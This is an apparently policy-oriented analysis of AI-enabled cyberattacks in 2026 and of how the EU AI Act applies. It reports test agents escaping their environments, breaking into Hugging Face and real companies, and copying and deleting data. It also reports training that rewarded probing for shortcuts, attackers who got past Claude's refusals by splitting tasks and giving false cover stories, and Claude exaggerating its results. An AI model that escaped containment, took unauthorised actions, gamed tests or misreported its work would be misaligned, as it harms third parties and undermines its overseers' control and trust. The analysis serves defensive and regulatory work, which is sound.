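A developer's own products are the easiest case. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the model's system card, the developer's published report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The appendix covers Dots, always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI knew about this use because it had built the agents itself.

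Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a model's or system's risks stay fairly stable after release. The Code handles change better than the Act, but it still relies on the model developer noticing what other companies have built.

### How developers and AISI tested models in 2026

Tests in 2026 involved much more than asking a chatbot for exploit code. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 reports five cyber evaluations, including tests of how well the model could find flaws in real software and exploit them. Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 specifically for hacking. The model performed better than Opus 4.8 but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws.

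AISI also tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. According to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, each attempt could use 100 million tokens, and the model completed one of the networks, "The Last Ones", in 8 of 10 attempts. A budget that large partly approximates the persistence of a well-funded attacker. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so small differences between models on this network may be due to chance.

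Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Tests on the early version had led some people to conclude that the model was nothing special. A developer that tests weeks before release could underestimate its model in the same way.

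Anthropic says it is standard to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards that protect released models. This gives a better estimate of what a model could do if an attacker got around those safeguards, though it also makes containment important in case of accidents.

Some of these tests used simple scaffolds. Given only Claude Code and a one-paragraph instruction, Mythos Preview could find serious flaws, which supports Happe and Cito's view that strong models need little help. That result does not show how much Mythos Preview could do in an elaborate scaffold.

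OpenAI's rating system accounts for tools more explicitly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It says that, "with the right tools and access", Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore gives the model a rating that describes what it can do as part of a larger system.

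Fortune (2026) reported that in one of the tests behind this, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of 20 serious vulnerabilities and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The Code's open-ended testing should reveal this kind of unexpected ability.

Irregular, an outside evaluator, reached a more limited conclusion than OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have defined a well-protected system differently. They may also have used different scaffolds or budgets. Any of these differences would be enough to explain why their conclusions differ.

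A test also cannot measure what a better scaffold adds if the model already has a perfect score. In Irregular's individual tests, Astra averaged 100% on network attacks and on vulnerability research. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, which leaves a builder plenty of room to improve the result.

Scaffolds can also change a model's safety behaviour. Gertler and colleagues report an OpenAI experiment on whether models attack systems outside their assigned target. In preliminary results, the rate of such attacks could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a finished product's scaffold and instructions instead of a research set-up. This figure comes from one company's test, but it shows that tests run with a research scaffold can overstate a danger as well as understate it.

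The 2026 tests meet the Code's first aim fairly well, because they give models tools, long budgets and whole networks to attack. A high score is enough to show that a model is dangerous. But the tests are weaker evidence about what will happen when someone else improves the scaffold, because a model that scores low in the testers' set-up may still be dangerous in a better one.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

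The most useful experiment would test every combination of several models, from small open-weight ones to the best closed ones, and several scaffolds, from a bare loop to something like Incalmo. Each combination would attack the same networks with the same time and token limits. Researchers would record refusals separately from failures caused by lack of ability, since the two call for different safeguards.

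The networks would need some active defenders and some unknown flaws. Some of the networks would have to stay secret, because developers might train on published ones. Testers should also do enough runs to tell a real improvement from luck.

This would be affordable. Singer and colleagues estimated that testing nine systems with ten models on all 40 of their networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days:

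9 × 10 × 40 × 5 = 18,000 attempts, at up to $15 and 75 minutes each

They decided against it, but the 937-day estimate is based on running one attempt at a time. Running 100 copies of the networks at once would take less than ten days, though the extra machines would add to the cost. Current models might need larger budgets per attempt, but a government institute or a large developer could still pay for it.

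The developer's own tests would be a good guide to the danger if scaffolds added less and less as models improved. But if elaborate scaffolds still added a lot to even the best models, regulators would have a strong reason to require tests of the finished agent. The answer might also depend on the task, since scaffolds could add little to finding flaws but much more to crossing a defended network.

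A grid can include only scaffolds that already exist, so it can't show whether developers can predict the effect of future ones. To test that, each developer could give the AI Office a sealed forecast, before releasing a model, of the highest score anyone will get from it within a year. Independent teams would then try to beat the forecast score after three, six and twelve months, using whatever new scaffolds had appeared. After a few models, the AI Office would know how large the developers' errors usually were and could set the safety margin accordingly.

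## Who can detect and stop an attack

Tests before release will miss some dangerous combinations of model and scaffold, so someone has to be able to detect an attack in progress and stop it. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025 is a good first case because the company described both what it saw and what it did.

### The espionage campaign

The attackers' framework used Claude Code to run ordinary security tools. Small connecting programs let Claude run commands on other machines, operate a web browser and check whether an exploit had worked. According to Anthropic, most of the attackers' own programming went into connecting these parts. The framework also kept records that let the attackers resume an operation days later.

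The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was at most about 14% (10 minutes out of 70), which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

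Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but such work can look harmless when it is split into pieces, and the operators' false story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The company does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers went unnoticed.

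A ban stops attackers from using the model, but it does not remove them from networks they have already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. The victims still had to find and close off that access themselves, so notifying them mattered too.

Because the attackers were both scaffold builder and deployer, the model developer was the only party that regulation could reach.

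### What outsiders doubted

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had published too little evidence. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the company for describing things that existing tools could do and for giving outsiders little way to check its claims. The heise online article *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the disclosure a "marketing stunt".

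One complaint was that Anthropic gave no indicators of compromise, which are traces (such as network addresses) that other organisations can look for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that, without them, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. By contrast, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese campaign.

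This criticism is fair. When a developer keeps its evidence private, other defenders depend on it to warn them of attacks. Anthropic did include indicators for several groups in its next major set of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026.

The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to check, because it depends on logs that only Anthropic holds. The company admits that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Claude may therefore have done less than half of the useful work, even if the figure is correct.

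*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group used 30 attack techniques, all of them ordinary. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many, but the group received the maximum risk score. The paper attributes the difference to the scaffold, which let Claude link the techniques into a whole operation. Guru, Moix and Klein work for Anthropic and devised the score themselves, so this is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that a developer looking only for unusual techniques could miss its most dangerous users.

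### If the model had been open-weight

If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have had no account to close and would have received no requests, so it could not have noticed the attack or warned the victims. It could have made its next model safer, but the attackers could have kept using the old one.

The ability to detect and stop an attack depends more on who runs the model than on whether its parameters are public. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who used DeepSeek with a free scaffold called Hermes Agent. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, but the hacker used its hosted service. DeepSeek could therefore have seen and refused the requests, just as Anthropic could with Claude.

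The party running the model may also be a stranger who knows nothing about the attack. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the operators of an attack agent sent it their full instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes how the agent used other people's models to plan and carry out break-ins, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The original developer of such a model is not involved. The owner pays for the computing and can switch the model off, but only after noticing the misuse.

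Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, which nobody else can switch off. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. Leading closed models blocked its requests for help reconstructing the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 log events.

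The chipmaker Nvidia cited the case when it announced an alliance for open security tools. Members of the alliance and other companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he rejected the claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted models rigorously tested before release to determine whether they raise the risk. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both companies have a commercial interest in the debate.

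The Hugging Face case shows that defenders need at least one capable model that won't refuse their requests in an emergency. It's weaker evidence that the model has to be open-weight, because a closed model they had prior approval to use for security work might have worked as well. Amodei's focus on testing before release makes sense especially for open-weight models, because the developer can't stop misuse after releasing them.

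### If someone else hosts the scaffold

Suppose a customer of the Lyon company uses Ferret to attack a hospital. Ferret runs on the company's servers, which hold the target's address, the task list and the result of every command. The American model developer receives separate requests, mixed with those of the company's other customers. The developer may be able to piece together some of the attack, but the Lyon company can see all of it if it checks its servers.

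The Lyon company can also intervene more precisely, by stopping one run or closing one customer's account. The developer can block individual requests, but if that fails, it may have to cut off the Lyon company and every bank that uses Ferret. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring the company to label each customer's requests with a code, so that the developer could block one customer without knowing its identity.

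There is little public evidence about misuse of commercially hosted hacking agents, so this argument relies mostly on how such services work. Stolen access is a better-documented example of how a developer can be mistaken about who is sending requests. If an attacker steals a customer's API key, a secret code that lets a program use the customer's account, the attack appears to come from the customer.

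In Anthropic's September cases, a French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys for a month-long campaign and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks. The customer whose key was stolen may notice first, because their bill goes up. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that in some cases fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in one day.

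### If the scaffold is free and runs in private

ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing scaffold released in July 2026, shows how little control a developer has over free code after releasing it. It has no model of its own and can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*).

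ARTEX's author had already taken the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, saying it was only for authorised tests, but copies and a commercial version continued to spread. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers.

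If ARTEX calls a hosted model, the host can still see the requests. If both the scaffold and the model run on the attacker's own machines, perhaps nobody upstream sees anything. The target then has to detect the attack, or the attacker has to make a mistake that reveals it. Unit 42 discovered the Zhuhai hacker only because the agent, while following an instruction, accidentally published the hacker's whole working folder, including target lists and session logs.

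Targets have some chance of noticing an attack. The FBI says ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alerts, but its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

The table compares these arrangements. It assumes that each party looks at the information it has, which many may not do.

| Arrangement | Model developer | Scaffold builder | Who else may notice |
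|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, attackers' own scaffold | Sees the requests. Can block them and ban accounts | Is the attacker | The target |
| Open-weight model on the attackers' machines, their own scaffold | Sees nothing and can stop nothing | Is the attacker | The target |
| Hosted model, scaffold hosted by a company | Sees fragments. Can block requests or cut off the company | Sees targets, plans and results. Can stop a run or close an account | The target |
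| Hosted model, free scaffold run in private | Sees the requests. Can block them and ban accounts | Sees nothing. Can take down the original code but not copies | The target |
| Open-weight model and free scaffold, both run in private | Sees nothing and can stop nothing | Sees nothing. Can take down the original code but not copies | The target |
| Hosted model reached with a stolen key | Sees requests under a customer's name. Can cancel the key | Depends on the scaffold | The key's owner, and the target |

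### Which case is becoming common

Free scaffolds have become common among the attackers that investigators catch. Anthropic writes that the method it documented in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Several of these attackers used the public scaffold PentAGI or versions of it. Google found attackers using five open-source scaffolds in real intrusions, including ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike AI.

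It is less clear where the models run. The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Those models showed no obvious safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to outside providers, so many of these models may be running on a company's servers. The host could then watch and intervene, but apparently doesn't.

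The model an attacker chooses may not be the one that answers. In September, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers as their own (CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). If so, Anthropic may have been able to see some requests that attackers thought they were sending to DeepSeek.

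Some attackers combine hosted and private models. On an exposed server, Google found a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several frontier models and several local ones. The framework compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that the evidence doesn't show how many of the French websites that interested the operator were compromised.

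All this evidence is biased, because Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, and security companies tend to find attackers who leave a server open or send their instructions to a decoy. A careful group running its own model and scaffold might not appear in either set of reports. The 2026 cases are therefore good evidence that free scaffolds are spreading, but they can't show that fully private attacks are rare.

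These attacks also don't always succeed. The Zhuhai hacker went after more than 460 targets, but all the autonomous attempts failed, and the hacker carried out every break-in that Unit 42 confirmed manually. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that AI attacks were still rare and mostly not very successful.

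That judgement already looks dated. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a gang in South Korea stole about 8.2 million records in attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Police arrested seven suspects, so the people who run these agents can sometimes be caught, though in this case only after the thefts.

### Requiring an off switch

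After the Hugging Face break-in, US lawmakers proposed that developers build in a "kill switch". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes this as the option to suspend or shut down a model when it poses severe risks.

Developers of hosted models can mostly shut them off already, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A law could still help by requiring developers to test the off switch, making it cover copies on cloud platforms, and settling who may order its use.

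Switching off a whole model to stop one attacker also cuts off every hospital and security team that uses it. A shutdown makes more sense if the model is out of control or its safeguards have failed for everyone. For an ordinary attack, the developer can ban an account or block a request. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets.

Speed matters at least as much as the power to act. Anthropic took ten days to map the 2025 campaign. In a case Google investigated in 2026, attackers built an agent inside a victim's cloud account and stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026)). Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block some prohibited requests, such as those for developing ransomware,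 as they arrive. Automatic blocking is probably the only developer control fast enough to stop a three-hour intrusion.

A regulator is unlikely to be better at detecting and stopping an attack. The EU's AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of whom work on AI safety. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to intervene in what agents do. The law would therefore have to let developers act against an attack first and explain their actions afterwards.

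A suspension duty would also miss several cases altogether:

- Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves would be unaffected.
- A foreign developer might ignore the order, and American law may have little hold on it.
- Attackers with access to several models could switch to another one.
- Attackers who had already stolen passwords or installed a way back into a network could continue by hand.

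There is some evidence that attackers switch models when a provider blocks them. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests from an account that the company believes was linked to the Zhuhai hacker, and its systems later disabled the account. Unit 42 thinks controls like these probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek, and the campaign continued without OpenAI's model.

Developers cannot recall downloaded copies of open-weight models, so strictly applying the duty to these models would amount to a ban on publishing powerful ones. Lawmakers who want that ban should say so directly. If they exempt open-weight models, the duty will apply only where developers already have the most control. The Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models, and a block before release could cover open-weight models too. Far more would then depend on the tests used to decide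 which models to block.

### How to find out who has control

A party has effective control if it can notice an attack in time and end it. Published cases rarely show both. A shared register of incidents could record where the model ran, which scaffold the attackers used, who noticed first and how long it took to stop them. It should also record whether the attackers returned with another model. Victims, developers and cloud companies would each have to contribute, because their logs cover different parts of an attack.

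The ARTEX installations that the FBI examined may already contain some of this information, since their settings could show how many called a hosted model and how many used a private one. The sample would over-represent careless attackers, but it would still be better than guessing from the names of the models.

An experiment could avoid that bias. A team with permission could attack copies of the same company network under each arrangement in the table. The monitoring staff at the developer, the scaffold company and the target would not know when to expect attacks. The team would record who raised the alarm and how far the agent had got by then. It would also run many legitimate tests, because a monitor could catch attackers simply by blocking every penetration tester.

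In half of the attacks on hosted models, the developer would close the account partway through, and the team would continue with any other model it could get. If the agent resumed within minutes and succeeded just as often, a single developer would have little control. If its success rate fell from, say, 60% to 20%, being able to withdraw a model would be very useful, even though attackers could get another one.

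## Whether the law reaches agents that were never sold

The AI agents behind the best-known break-ins of summer 2026 were being tested, not sold as products. OpenAI's were being tested in the company's own research environment, and Anthropic's on tests that an outside evaluator had built. OpenAI had no plans to sell the model that did most of the damage. The AI Act mostly regulates what companies supply to others, and it is unclear whether a developer's duty to reduce systemic risk already applies before a model is released.

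### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts, had flagged the activity. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which traces the attack from 9 to 13 July.

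On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been attempting ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, without OpenAI's usual classifiers. They had no direct internet access during the test, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

Two models took part. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that only a few staff used and that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist at hard tasks and to work with other agents. The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, although the version in the test ran with reduced safeguards. Together, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Sol's agents played a smaller part, running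 code on one worker and copying some rows of private data.

On 19 July, six days after the main break-in, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI linked this activity to the break-in the next day, after comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face. Earlier, in late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, days before the break-in. The company accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

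OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to both the training and the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Training had also rewarded attempts to probe the test environment for shortcuts, and these attempts became more common as training went on.

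### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three sets of break-ins, all during capture-the-flag exercises from the outside evaluator Irregular. The prompts said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

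| Model | Market status | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Released the following month | Systems belonging to third parties |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Released | A real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released to vetted organisations | 15 systems that installed its booby-trapped software package and, through one of them, a security company's database |
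| Internal research model | Unreleased | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets. It stopped once it recognised that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models had followed their instructions while falsely believing that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* similarly attributes the shared-name case to "human oversight" in choosing the fictional company's name. Irregular thinks the episode reveals little about any particular model, because the real site was so badly secured that most leading models could have broken in.

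Outside experts criticized Irregular's account of the name clash. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward points out that the account implies three different causes without settling on one: a failed check, an unavoidable limitation, and a domain that became relevant only later.

The more important dissent came from Anthropic itself. After a longer investigation, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and concluded that they had also reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

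Anthropic also built a simulation of a faulty exercise and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The results may not carry over to real systems, but they suggest that harmful behavior depends heavily on the model, even when the test set-up stays the same. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate them.

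A case at the UK's AISI also counts against blaming only the set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### The exemption and the duty

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use.

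*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers who think the Act does not reach these tests rely on the research exemption. The definition of a provider also supports their view. A company becomes the provider of a model by developing it *and* placing it on the market, so until then there is arguably no provider for Article 55 to bind. On this reading, the word "development" would still have a purpose, because it would cover risks that began while a model now on sale was being developed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no clear consensus on models still in testing.

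Four members of the European Parliament, including the lead negotiator on the Act, Brando Benifei, also argue that current rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase. The European Commission disagrees, but its officials have described its position in different ways:

- The Commission told Soares that the duties apply across a model's whole life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement.
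- In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, spokesman Thomas Regnier says the law is enforceable from the testing phase if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market.
- An unnamed official in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test and affects the EU market.

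The official's version is the hardest to defend. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has supplied the model, and an agent's escape does not change that. The official's version also works badly for a hazard obligation. If the duty begins when an agent gets out, the Commission can demand a report and a clean-up, but it can hardly fault the developer for skipping a risk assessment that was not yet required.

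The last sentence of Article 2(8) helps the Commission somewhat, because it withdraws the exemption from "testing in real world conditions". An agent that attacks real companies is operating in real conditions. But the Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which suggests that the trial must be planned to take place there. OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to stay inside a laboratory or simulation.

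The whole-life version fits a preventive duty much better, and the Code of Practice supports it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that, under the Code, developers should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and continue development only if the risks are acceptable. The Code cannot widen the Act's scope. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so if they broke its commitments, they could not easily use it to show compliance with the law.

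### Sold, sold later and never sold

GPT-5.6 Sol is the easiest case for the Commission, because Article 2(8) exempts only activity before supply and OpenAI was already supplying Sol. OpenAI could reply that the tested version, which had reduced safeguards, was a separate and unreleased model. That reply looks weak because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. But Sol is of limited use to the Commission because it caused only a small part of the damage.

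The early version of Opus 4.6 was unreleased at the time of the January break-in, so on the lawyers' reading the break-in fell outside the Act. Anthropic owed a full risk assessment once it released Opus 4.6 in February, but it did not find the break-in until August. The Commission could ask whether that assessment was good enough when Anthropic had a record of a real attack and had not noticed it. The exemption would not apply to that complaint, because it would concern a model on the market.

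Irregular says its tests normally include a model intended for release and another for comparison. If the comparison model is already on sale, the law could cover a mistake in the test for that model but exempt the same mistake for the unreleased one, even if both attack the same company.

The hardest case is the OpenAI research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The guidelines might cover an unreleased model if it shares a pre-training run with one that the developer later sells, but OpenAI says only that the research model was comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI says that another internal model, which gained administrator access in OpenAI's own network on 19 July, belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training (the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour). If those two share a pre-training run, the Commission could treat the internal model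 as an earlier stage of Astra, which went on sale in September, though OpenAI calls it a distinct model.

Pistillo, who works for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that a developer that uses an AI system inside its own company may have "put it into service", since the Act's definition includes supply for one's own use in the EU. Pistillo would exclude only research and testing before internal use begins, and systems that exist solely for scientific research. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the articles, and it would probably cover a model that writes a company's commercial software. It applies less clearly to OpenAI's model, because the company describes it as a research prototype and there is no sign that staff used it in the EU.

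California's SB 53 avoids this difficulty by requiring large frontier developers to address catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their models. A developer therefore cannot escape the duty by never selling the model. The EU's legislators did not write a similar provision, which makes the Commission's task harder.

### Whether a faulty test can breach a duty about a model

Even if Article 55 applied, the Commission would have to explain how a mistake in a test environment breached it. The Article sets no standards for test software. Irregular built the exercises, but it is not the provider of any of the models.

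Testing is nevertheless part of development. Telling a capable model to hack with its safeguards off is an obvious risk, and a developer that assesses such risks should check that the test environment is isolated. Hiring an evaluator does not transfer that duty. Anthropic seems to accept this in practice. It acknowledges that both it and the evaluator could have checked the internet connections and monitored the runs, and says it is making the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

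A defence lawyer would answer that Article 55 concerns *systemic* risk, whereas Anthropic's most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of one company's database. The Commission could respond that it only has to prove the developer failed to assess a danger that could have led to large-scale harm. That is the better view of a preventive duty, but a small accident is weak evidence of a large danger unless the Commission can show how the same failure could have ended much worse. This is easier to show in the Hugging Face case, where the agents took only about 13 hours to get from one worker to high-level access across several clusters.

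The disagreement over what failed matters here too. If the open connection alone explained what happened, Anthropic could say that it had assessed Claude properly and that a contractor had made an error. Its later findings make that defence harder to sustain, because Anthropic now accepts that its checks before release did not warn of misalignment this severe. A model assessment should look for a model's readiness to attack real systems. It is harder for OpenAI to separate the two causes, because it trained the model and built the environment itself.

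Irregular's mistake also affected other customers. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a separate case in which one of its models attacked a real website during an Irregular test, and Meta has reported a similar break-in. A duty that binds only developers could therefore lead to three cases against developers over one badly chosen name, and none against Irregular, which chose it. That duty would at least give developers a reason to inspect their evaluators more closely. A direct duty on evaluators would be more efficient, but the Act has no evaluator role.

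### What the Commission has done so far

On 31 July, Commission officials said both companies had briefed them on the summer's incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Soares reports that the Commission has since acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. If the Commission considers that report compulsory, it already thinks the duty to report serious incidents can apply during testing.

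The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This view of security is broader than the wording of Article 55, which refers to protecting the model and its hardware, because it includes protecting other people from the model.

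In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November. The Commission had asked how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

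On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

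The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may be limited in using it, because its power to impose fines began on 2 August, after all the break-ins described here. The companies will probably argue that a penalty would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after that date, such as an overdue report or an outdated risk assessment. It can also punish a misleading answer to its questions, which is "finable on its own", the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web.

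The Commission's other powers are poorly suited to these cases. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but OpenAI's research model was never on the market, and the company has already deactivated and encrypted it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can always say it has shut one model down and is using another. Pandit wants regulators to specify what they can require in future, such as cutting off internet access until a safety problem is fixed.

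### An attacker's private agent

Attackers don't place their agents on the market either. Suppose a gang writes its own version of Ferret and uses it only for its own break-ins. If the gang works inside the EU, it has probably put an AI system into service for its own use, so the Act may apply even though nobody bought anything. But a hacking agent is normally not high-risk, so there is almost nothing to enforce. A gang outside the EU might come under the Act if its agent's output is "used in the Union", though it would be odd to call the victim of a command its user. Even if the Act did apply, the gang would have the same few duties.

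The law reaches the model more easily than the private agent built around it, because Article 55 covers the model's use even in a scaffold that nobody outside the gang has seen. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers kept their framework private but used a model that Anthropic was selling.

The gap is largest if attackers steal a model before its release. On the lawyers' reading, Article 55's duty to protect a model against theft does not apply until the developer supplies the model. A company could then keep its most capable model unreleased for months without any security duty under the Article, and a thief could build it into a private agent to which the Act barely applies. This is a strong reason to prefer the Commission's reading, under which the duty covers the model's whole life, but it does not prove that legislators adopted that reading.

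Gori also notes that under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. For AI, he asks whether a company need only say it did not want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. A preventive duty requires that examination, because otherwise a careless laboratory would have the same excuse as a careful one.

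### What a decision or ruling would settle

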